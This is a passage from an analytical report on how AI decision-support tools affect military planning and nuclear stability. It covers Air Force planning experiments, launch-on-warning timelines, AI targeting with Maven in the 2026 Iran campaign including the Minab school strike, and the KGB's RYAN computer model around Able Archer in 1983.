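A practised crew doing routine work would probably score well above 48 per cent. The result still matters, because staff in a war would also face unfamiliar problems with little time. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Ohlund as saying that the group included both senior and junior operators. But without knowing how many operators took part or how many plans they wrote, outsiders cannot tell how much the 48 per cent depends on a few people performing unusually badly. Even a large number of plans would be weak evidence if they came from a handful of scenarios,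 since one misread detail could spoil every plan for the same problem.

The Air Force ran the experiments, released the results and hopes to use those results to write requirements for software it will buy, but its officers have been fairly candid. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, generating courses of action instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 8 per cent. The same arithmetic limits the gains from faster missile design.

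A later Air Force experiment, in May 2026, came closer to measuring a whole job. It combined recommending actions against a target, matching weapons to those actions, and adding the supporting forces. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the team's week of practice. Still, a factor of five or six is probably a better guide than a factor of 400 to the speedup a headquarters would notice.

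To apply these results to a real headquarters, researchers would need to test experienced crews doing familiar work on their own classified systems. Half the crews should use the software first, so that practice does not favour it, and the judges should not know who wrote which plan. Planning time should be measured until a commander approves the plan, and the scenario should include an enemy who jams signals and plants false information. The Air Force would also have to publish every tool's scores.

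Better simulation might reduce the time people spend checking plans. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to let commanders test courses of action during live operations, which current command software cannot do. A simulation could flag a plan that runs out of fuel, but without weather data it will also miss the problem with the infrared weapon. Corbett's early experiments found both benefits and practical constraints.

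### The half-hour after a launch

All these tests concerned conventional battles, in which a few minutes' delay might mean losing an aircraft or missing a target. In nuclear strategy, the shortest deadlines come from missile flight times. A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen in those 30 minutes if the president wanted to launch on warning. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who campaigned against launch on warning.

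| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI might change (a rough judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust | Almost nothing |
| 1–4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are of an attack | Could save a minute or two |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach | Little, since people still have to answer |
| 9–10 | A general briefs the president on the options | Little, since the main options already exist |
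| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and teams confirm the attack | Faster analysis, but only once the missiles are in view |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Could gain time saved elsewhere |
| 17–22 | The president gives the order, staff transmit it and crews check the codes | A little, with some risk to safeguards |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Nothing |

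Blair estimates that the president would have seven minutes to deliberate, but other estimates differ. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates two or three minutes at best for weighing the options.

If the missile came from a nearby submarine, the president might have no time to decide. According to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), all the silo missiles could be launched less than five minutes after the order, while the 2019 timeline allows about ten. If a warhead could reach the silos in 15 minutes, the deadline for the order would fall between the fifth and tenth minutes, and on Blair's timeline the briefing ends in the tenth minute.

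AI could give the president more time to decide, but the value of that time depends on which step it shortens. If software cut the first assessment from three minutes to one, the briefing could end at minute 8, leaving him nine minutes to think instead of seven. During the extra two minutes he would have only the satellite's evidence, because the ground radars would not yet have detected anything. A minute saved after the order would be worth more, since he could wait until minute 18 to decide and hear more from the radar teams. However, much of the time after the order is spent checking codes that prevent an unauthorised launch.

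Software like that tested in DASH would save almost none of these minutes, because the military wrote its main nuclear options long ago and an aide carries them beside the president. It could help if the president wanted an option that was not among them. At present he can ask US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative if time permits. A quick draft of a smaller response might keep him from choosing a massive one, although he would have to judge an unfamiliar plan in the few minutes left.

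The president has to decide by minute 17 only if he wants the silo missiles launched before they are hit. American submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out that waiting gives leaders more time to understand what has happened and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. If the attack is real, however, waiting means accepting nuclear explosions on American soil. Some analysts see nothing inherently destabilising in the option to launch promptly, since a president can decline to use it and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Blair was less confident, saying that exercises still put presidents under heavy pressure to decide quickly, sometimes after a briefing of only 30 seconds. Given those habits, officers might use any minutes that AI saved to ask for an answer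 sooner.

### Whether faster planning hurries a rival

Faster planning could still shorten decision time indirectly, by making the other side fear an attack with less notice. Suppose state A learns to plan strikes in one minute instead of 19. If state B responds by acting on earlier and weaker signs of attack, its leaders will have shortened their own decision time, even though missile flight times are unchanged.

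The US joint force "must make decisions faster than any adversary", according to Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. This ambition is public, so Russian and Chinese officers can read about it too. Blair described a similar reaction in the American system, without any AI. To relieve the pressure of a short deadline, officers have to start the process earlier, when they know less about whether a launch is a threat. As a result, according to Blair, they had notified presidents of ambiguous events several times, whereas even the close calls of the Cold War had not reached the president.

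DASH supports only the first step of this argument, that software can draft plans faster. The next step holds only if planning was what delayed A's attack. An American bomber needs about eight hours to fly from its home base to the borders of its likely targets, so saving 18 minutes of planning shortens the operation by less than 4 per cent. An attacker who chooses when to launch a surprise strike can also write the plan months in advance. B loses very little warning in either case, unless its leaders misunderstand what the software does.

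Planning speed matters much more against targets that move. Suppose B's mobile launcher stops for 30 minutes. A needs ten minutes to find it and 19 to plan a strike, and A's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, so the launcher leaves nine minutes before the missile lands. If planning takes one minute, the missile arrives after 21 minutes and destroys the launcher. B therefore has reason to worry about fast planning if A can already find its launchers, but finding them is much harder than drafting the plan.

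Even then, B would not have to fire earlier. It could move the launcher every 15 minutes or rely on submarines that can wait. A could also use the time it saves to delay its own decision. But B's leaders cannot count on A to wait, and building more submarines is expensive and takes years. It would take them only an afternoon to order missile crews to launch on warning.

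## AI targeting in the 2026 air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel bombed Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 7 April. American staff used AI to help choose and plan strikes on thousands of targets. The two air forces also hunted Iran's mobile launchers, so the campaign offers some evidence on whether fast planning helps an attacker destroy them. That evidence is uncertain because most figures come from governments at war or from anonymous officials.

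### From a satellite image to a strike

American headquarters used the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 programme to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch (Pigman, *AI at war*, 2026). The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Maven first combines data. By 2024, the version used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the programme, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is right, software that gathered the data instantly would make the whole job about 33 times faster, even if the analysis took as long as before.

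Image-recognition models then draw a box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. Once the analyst accepts a target, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer reviews the options and either authorises the strike or sends the file to someone more senior, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Staff can watch the result on the same screen. They previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this work.

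The language model in Maven was Claude, made by Anthropic. Users reached it through a Palantir program that lets them question the data in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, draft courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), by Washington Post reporters in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that Maven suggested targets for Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, adds that the system recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

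None of these accounts separates Claude's work from that of Maven's older software. Some of what outsiders know about the language tools comes from Palantir's demonstrations, one of which showed capabilities the company had not yet built. Hours before the war, the administration banned Anthropic from government systems because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The military had six months to replace Claude and kept using it in the meantime.

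People still made the decisions, at least formally. In American practice, lawyers review each target and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign remains unclear. Before approving a target, a person may study the evidence for an hour or only glance at a screen. An Israeli officer who had used a different program, Lavender, in Gaza told journalists that he spent 20 seconds on each target.

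### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March, 12,300 by 1 April and more than 13,000 by 9 April, two days after the ceasefire. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, though CSIS does not give that figure.

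Cooper made a much smaller claim, describing the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Scale could mean targets, aircraft or bombs. If he meant targets, American forces could already hit about 500 in a day in 2003, without Maven, and that number has roughly doubled since.

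The factor of ten may come from a different measurement, the speed of preparing targets. CSIS also cites an anonymous official who credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in this speed, and language models with a further fivefold increase. Preparing targets ten times faster lets an air force strike ten times as many only if it also has enough aircraft and weapons.

In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The software allowed about a hundredth as many people to produce the same output. This suggests that a large enough staff could have prepared the first day's strikes on Iran without AI, as one did for Iraq.

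The United States and Israel also had plenty of time to prepare. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, and many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence. The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades.

AI probably mattered more for late changes. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, as the administration demanded an overwhelming assault. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg account in the Los Angeles Times of an internal Pentagon investigation.

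The pace after the first day also suggests that software did not set the limit. Pigman cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The official totals are consistent with this, at 6,800 targets between 11 March and 1 April, or about 320 a day. Maven was presumably no worse in the third week than on the first day, and its users had more practice, but they no longer had a long list of fixed sites that nobody had bombed yet.

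The campaign also ran down US weapons stocks. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year, and roughly 1,100 stealthy long-range cruise missiles, about half its stock, according to a New York Times report in the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Israel had struck 3,400 targets by 11 March, which would be 38 per cent of the combined total if none of them overlapped with the American ones.

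CSIS does not estimate how much of the campaign's tempo was due to AI, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. On the available evidence, AI greatly reduced the labour of targeting and probably helped sustain several hundred strikes a day for five weeks, but it explains little of the first day's tempo. Cooper said only that some processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds, which does not support Vision of Humanity's claim that he seemingly confirmed the Army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

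### The search for Iran's launchers

Airfields and headquarters do not move, so old target lists work well against them. Mobile launchers are a harder test of AI targeting, and one that matters more for nuclear deterrence. Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 ballistic-missile launchers before the war, according to the news site Digitpatrox. Later estimates became public through leaks to CNN (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*), the Washington Post (in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months*, 2026) and the New York Times.

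| Date (2026) | Whose estimate | Launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | About 60% destroyed or disabled | Digitpatrox |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational, leaving out those buried or blocked in | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact, perhaps including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early May | A US official | About 75% of the pre-war number remaining | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
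| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% still in the field | Oman Observer |

Much of the disagreement in April came from definitions. Israel's 60 per cent included about 200 launchers destroyed and 80 trapped in tunnels. If the trapped ones count as survivors, 270 of the 470 were left, or 57 per cent, close to the American figure of about half.

The May estimates are harder to reconcile. If Iran still had 70 to 75 per cent of 470 launchers, it had lost only about 120 to 140, fewer than the 200 that Israel said it had destroyed. Israel may have counted decoys or damaged vehicles as destroyed launchers. Iran may have repaired or replaced some launchers, or the Americans may have started from a different total. All of these counts come from governments with an interest in the result.

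Officials who wanted to show success preferred to count launches. On 19 March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that ballistic-missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. If half the launchers survived and fired a tenth as many missiles, each fired on average at a fifth of its earlier rate. Crews may have been trapped, saving missiles or afraid to come out. Keeping launchers from firing protects people in a conventional war, but it is much less useful against a nuclear force, because the launchers can fire later. By May, Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, according to American military intelligence.

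Better software would not have solved the attackers' main problem, which was reaching the tunnels Iran had spent decades building in rock. The attackers often knew where the entrances were, but the Pentagon had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea. It therefore tried to seal many entrances instead of destroying what was inside, and the Iranians dug them out again. Faster target recognition could have helped against launchers in the open, but two of CNN's sources said that Iran had managed to fire these and move them before anyone could track them.

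The usual comparison is with the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, which also lasted about six weeks. Coalition aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed around 100 mobile launchers, but the US Air Force's official survey of the war two years later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Crews saw signs of a launcher on 42 occasions and located it precisely enough to attack on only eight. Iraq's rate of fire nevertheless fell sharply after about the first ten days, much as Iran's did.

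The estimates for 2026 look far better for the attacker, since even the most pessimistic American estimate is that Iran lost a quarter of its launchers. Some of that improvement is probably real, because drones can now watch an area for hours and software can search their video while analysts look elsewhere. But later checks did not support the impressive claims made in 1991, and the estimate of Iran's losses shrank within weeks of the ceasefire. The attackers have not published how many launchers they found in the open, how many of those Maven found first, or how long each strike took to arrive, so outsiders cannot separate AI's contribution from that of better sensors.

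Estimates of Iran's missile stock are no firmer. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) reports that in November American intelligence put the stock at 1,500 to 2,500, with low confidence. Iran had started the war with roughly 2,500 missiles, had since fired more than 2,200, and was building about 50 a month. Those numbers would leave about 725 by mid-November, even if bombing had destroyed none. At least one of the figures must be badly wrong, unless they count different kinds of missile. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's forces, says in the Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

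### The school at Minab

In the first hours of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

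The error began long before anyone used Maven. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By about 2017 a wall separated it from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as military. Staff fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day of the campaign.

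Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that looks for stale or inconsistent intelligence.

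Targeting databases already contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in a report carried by the television station KEYT. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts inside the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If these reports are right, Palantir's new function will help only when commanders are willing to stop and read what it finds.

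Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. If such a review took half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in 50 working hours each, while one person would need more than 12 weeks. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

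RUSI calls the strike a human error, and the evidence so far mostly supports that. People left the database uncorrected, set the deadline, ignored the warnings and approved the target. No public evidence shows that Claude or any image-recognition model identified the school as a military site, and one former senior defence official would be surprised if the school had not been on an older list. AI's established role is smaller. Maven turned a false database entry into a recommendation, in a process so fast that few people rechecked the entry. Some users also trusted Maven to do a check it was not built to do. The full investigation might change this assessment. In October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg report that DeCamp relays in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026).

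### What carries over to nuclear rivals

Iran was a much easier opponent than a nuclear power would be. It had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not risk nuclear retaliation if they missed a target. The White House claimed "overwhelming air dominance", which let aircraft return to the same areas for more than five weeks. A disarming strike on a nuclear power would have to work within hours, against an enemy that would be shooting down the drones the targeting software depends on.

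Even then, the results would not have been good enough. By Israel's count, the most favourable to the attackers, 20 to 25 per cent of Iran's launchers, or about 95 to 120 vehicles, could still fire after five weeks. If one in ten of those had carried a nuclear missile, Iran could have fired about ten nuclear missiles. No rational leader would start a war at that risk, and a commander using Maven could not honestly have promised a better result.

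Some nuclear forces could be more vulnerable than Iran's missile force was. A state attacking nuclear forces would not save its best bombs for another war, and might use nuclear weapons on the tunnels. Some nuclear powers also have far fewer launchers than Iran had. Iran's losses do not show how quickly an attacker could find North Korea's launchers, let alone China's or Russia's.

Minab is more directly relevant to a war between nuclear powers, which could involve equally hurried targeting from equally old databases. If a rival moved nuclear missiles into a base that American files still listed as conventional, planners could unknowingly strike part of its nuclear force, and its leaders would have little reason to believe the strike was a mistake. Planners would probably also be under more pressure to act on the first day's target list than they were against Iran.

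Warning systems are also vulnerable. Iran attacked American radars and early-warning sites around the Gulf with missiles and drones, and continued to do so months after the ceasefire. The same attacks by China or Russia would have raised the problem of entanglement that SIPRI's researchers describe.

### What Chinese analysts learned

Rivals learned about the campaign from its visible results, including the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening attack. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer who studies the Chinese military, collects Chinese military researchers' reactions in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Xu Fangming, of China's Academy of Military Science, wrote in April that the war had accelerated a shift from attacks that people direct one step at a time to networks in which AI links sensors and weapons. Scholars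 at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven and saw uses for AI at every stage from combining intelligence to planning routes.

Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at the same academy as Xu, is less impressed by the algorithms. He attributes the speed of American targeting to years of spying, technical collection and rehearsal before the war, and warns that powerful software is of little use if its information is unreliable or out of date. His explanation fits the tempo figures better than CSIS's does. It should also be fairly reassuring to Beijing, because a government can disrupt such preparation by moving its forces, changing their routines and planting false data.

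Several writers considered how to survive such an attack. Two of Kuang's colleagues, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, recommend spreading out command and preparing backup centres that can take over if the enemy destroys the main one. For a nuclear force, this could make a crisis more stable because waiting would be safer, but it could also mean that more officers are able to order a launch. Graham found no evidence that the Chinese military has turned any of these ideas into doctrine or purchases, and he thinks the war mainly confirmed what its researchers already believed.

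The war also led a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security to argue in May that data centres are becoming physical targets, because armed forces rely on AI to collect intelligence and aim weapons. Commercial cloud centres serve many customers at once, so an attacker could not easily damage the targeting software without also disrupting other customers.

Outside specialists disagree about whether the war has made China bolder. The consultancy Wikistrat surveyed ten experts in early April, and nearly all said the war had not made a Chinese move against Taiwan more likely. They reported that Chinese analysts admired the campaign's precision and use of AI but had noticed how quickly the United States was using up its munitions. By July, *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, was suggesting that Beijing might take a firmer line on security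 because it now saw the limits of American power more clearly.

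## The Soviet computer model of the nuclear balance, 1979–1984

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer program to help judge whether the Soviet Union was gaining or losing power relative to the United States. The program expressed the balance as a single number, which by 1984 had fallen close to the level the KGB considered critical. It was not AI in the modern sense, but it raised the same worry that leaders might trust a calculation they cannot check. Some writers link the program to November 1983, when they think the Soviet Union came close to starting a nuclear war, though other historians think Soviet leaders never came close to doing so.

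### A score out of a hundred

Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released part of it in 2015. The board had access to American intelligence files and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Its account of the model is second-hand, and censors blacked out several passages in that account.

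The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and told the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, that Western technology and relations with Washington had become too complicated to assess without a computer model. The database held 40,000 elements, each with its own weight, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

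The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike with a score of 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. The critical threshold was 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

A low score was alarming because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The program's designers started from the belief that American restraint depended on relative power, and the program only calculated how far Soviet power had fallen relative to American power. That belief also made it harder to distinguish a preventive attack from a pre-emptive one, because leaders who expect weakness to bring an enemy strike will see any attack they make out of weakness as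 pre-emptive.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. After a blacked-out passage, the report adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. Readers cannot tell who made this claim or how he knew. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to any military plan, or that the Politburo had decided how to respond to any particular score. It called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear".

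### What the weights could do

Nobody has published the model's weights. The board understood that the inputs reflected the factors Soviet officials thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Industrial output mattered a great deal in a war that lasted nearly four years on the eastern front, but it would matter much less in a nuclear war that could destroy both countries in a day.

An invented example shows how much depends on such a choice. Suppose a country has 80 per cent of its rival's military strength but 30 per cent of its economic strength, and a model combines the two figures. The country's forces and economy are the same in every row below.

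| Weight on the economy | Weight on military strength | Score | Meaning on the KGB's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 65 | Safe |
| 50% | 50% | 55 | Below the safe level |
| 70% | 30% | 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
| 80% | 20% | 40 | Critical |

An analyst who thinks industrial output decides long wars would choose a weight near the bottom of the table, while one who expects a short war would choose one near the top. In this example, adding ten percentage points to the weight on the economy lowers the score by five, the full gap between the Soviet score in 1984 and the critical threshold. The score would also fall if the American economy grew faster, even though Soviet missiles would be no easier to destroy.

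Having 40,000 inputs would have reduced the effect of careless errors, but not the effect of a fear that all the analysts shared. If all the inputs counted equally and analysts misjudged each by 10 per cent in a random direction, the errors would nearly cancel and the total would typically be off by about 0.05 per cent. But if anxious analysts marked every Soviet input down by 10 per cent, a true score of 50 would come out as 45.

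The board thought a computer model would have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The monthly score was built on the opinion that the Americans would attack a weaker Soviet Union. This opinion was harder to see and question in a score than if an officer had stated it, because someone could have asked him for his reasons. Economic forecasters still have to choose what to count, and a language model that gives strategic advice may have no explicit weights for the factors it considers that anyone could inspect.

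### Rewards for bad news

In early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence branch used a computer program developed several years earlier, presumably this one, to estimate world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That May, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made watching for signs of an attack the KGB's top priority. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

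The board uses the name RYAN for both the computer model and the search for warning signs. The model estimated whether the United States might be tempted to attack, while officers abroad looked for evidence that it had decided to. The model's low score gave the officers a reason to look harder, and some of what they found went into RYAN's database.

Some of the signs were sensible, such as unusual maintenance of nuclear missiles, but others were odd. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the KGB also planned to watch for full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

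In London, the KGB officers who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow kept asking for them. In March 1984 they sent a top-priority cable, marked strategically important, about a cruise-missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper. They also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of signs of a coming attack. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

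Reports usually reached Moscow without context or a named source, so analysts there could not easily tell a secret from a press cutting. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent and think a blood drive is twice as likely if an attack is coming as it would be otherwise. One report of a blood drive should raise the chance to about 2 per cent. If ten embassies forward the same news story and the analysts treat their reports as independent evidence, the chance rises to 91 per cent. Nobody knows whether the KGB made this mistake, but the board described a similar cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

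A rule Moscow imposed in February 1983 might have slowed the cycle. It required stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. A steady run of empty reports would have been good evidence that no attack was coming. But the London station often failed to send them, and headquarters had to issue reminders.

It is uncertain how much of this ever ran on a working computer. Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983, run by a KGB institute that studied technical problems. In October of that year the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. The Warsaw Pact services, which were supposed to share RYAN, did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Many officials also distrusted the idea. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence,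 called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", and a senior Communist Party official warned in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979, unless the KGB kept its own model of the balance in Moscow while its allies helped design a separate one for warning signs. Miles relies heavily on East German and Czechoslovak files, which might contain little about a purely Soviet model, and the KGB's own archives are mostly closed. The board produced no printout from the model. Its figures are the best available, but nobody has confirmed them from Soviet documents.

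### Able Archer

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at a tense moment. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was also about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated, probably wrongly, that these could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. According to the board, Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

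That year NATO tested new communications and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights to watch, many more than in previous years. It grounded other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have more of them ready to fight. It also moved nuclear weapons to air units by helicopter and put some aircraft on 30 minutes' notice. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided that American forces should not match it. The board thought he decided correctly but said he and his colleagues had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them how worried Soviet leaders might be.

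Many writers have concluded that the world had a narrow escape. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) says the board's report shows the scare was real. The Archive, a research group, fought for 12 years to get that report released. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* describes a world on the brink of nuclear war. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by an agency historian, has a conclusion headed "The War Scare Was for Real".

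Miles traces most accounts of the near-miss to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up in the archives. The board also had evidence from American intelligence, which detected the Soviet military measures. Even so, the board was more cautious than its admirers are. It had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge", and American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war.

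Miles's best evidence is what the Soviet leaders did. A pre-emptive strike would have needed the Politburo's involvement. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt entirely with domestic business. At the next, on 24 November, members agreed not to shoot down any foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace again. East German officers had known the exercise's script in advance, and a spy inside NATO headquarters reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Several Soviet generals and diplomats later denied that anyone had expected an attack. They had an interest in looking calm, but their testimony is consistent with the record of the meetings.

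Two of Miles's other arguments are weaker. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script reached the use of nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would not have ended it then. But the board says aircraft were grounded until 10 November, and elsewhere in his article Miles says the nuclear part of the exercise began on 7 November. He also thinks the alert was partly meant to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But the board says Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures to be carried out secretly, which would not have served that purpose.

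The two sides also disagree about an earlier false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says that he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, and so prevented a panicked retaliation. According to Miles, the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted Petrov's judgement. If Miles is right, senior officers were willing to disbelieve a computer even when it reported an attack, and they would presumably have been at least as sceptical of a computer's score for the balance of power.

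Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two fears, since a leader can worry about an accidental war without believing that his enemy is planning a deliberate one. According to notes released by the National Security Archive, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, warned the former American ambassador Averell Harriman four times in a June 1983 meeting that war could come through miscalculation. On the present evidence, Soviet leaders did worry, and some of their forces prepared for war, but the claim that they nearly launched a strike in November 1983 goes well beyond what anyone has documented.

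### What the fear changed

Strategic stability can suffer even if nobody comes close to launching. Miles accepts that Soviet leaders feared new American missiles and missile defences could one day take away their ability to retaliate. That fear led the Soviet military to raise its readiness. According to the board, missile submarines on duty before 1980 had four hours to launch after receiving an order, and by some point between 1982 and 1985 they could do it in 20 minutes. In January 1983 the armed forces added an alert condition for a surprise attack already under way. These changes meet Acton's definition of instability.

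How much the model influenced these decisions is unknown. Soviet leaders had other reasons to feel vulnerable. Their bombers were not on alert, only about 15 to 18 per cent of their missile submarines were usually at sea, and an American spy ring had told them how well the US Navy could track those submarines. The board's account gives the model's score only for 1984, so outsiders cannot tell what it showed when the alerts began.

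If the near-miss account is right, a pessimistic model and many poor reports helped to frighten leaders who were already inclined to expect the worst, but if Miles is right, the model did little harm because the people who received its results mostly discounted them. His account is less reassuring about better models. Soviet officials distrusted RYAN because computers had often disappointed them, and a system with a good record on ordinary questions might meet less resistance when it was wrong about a rival's intentions.

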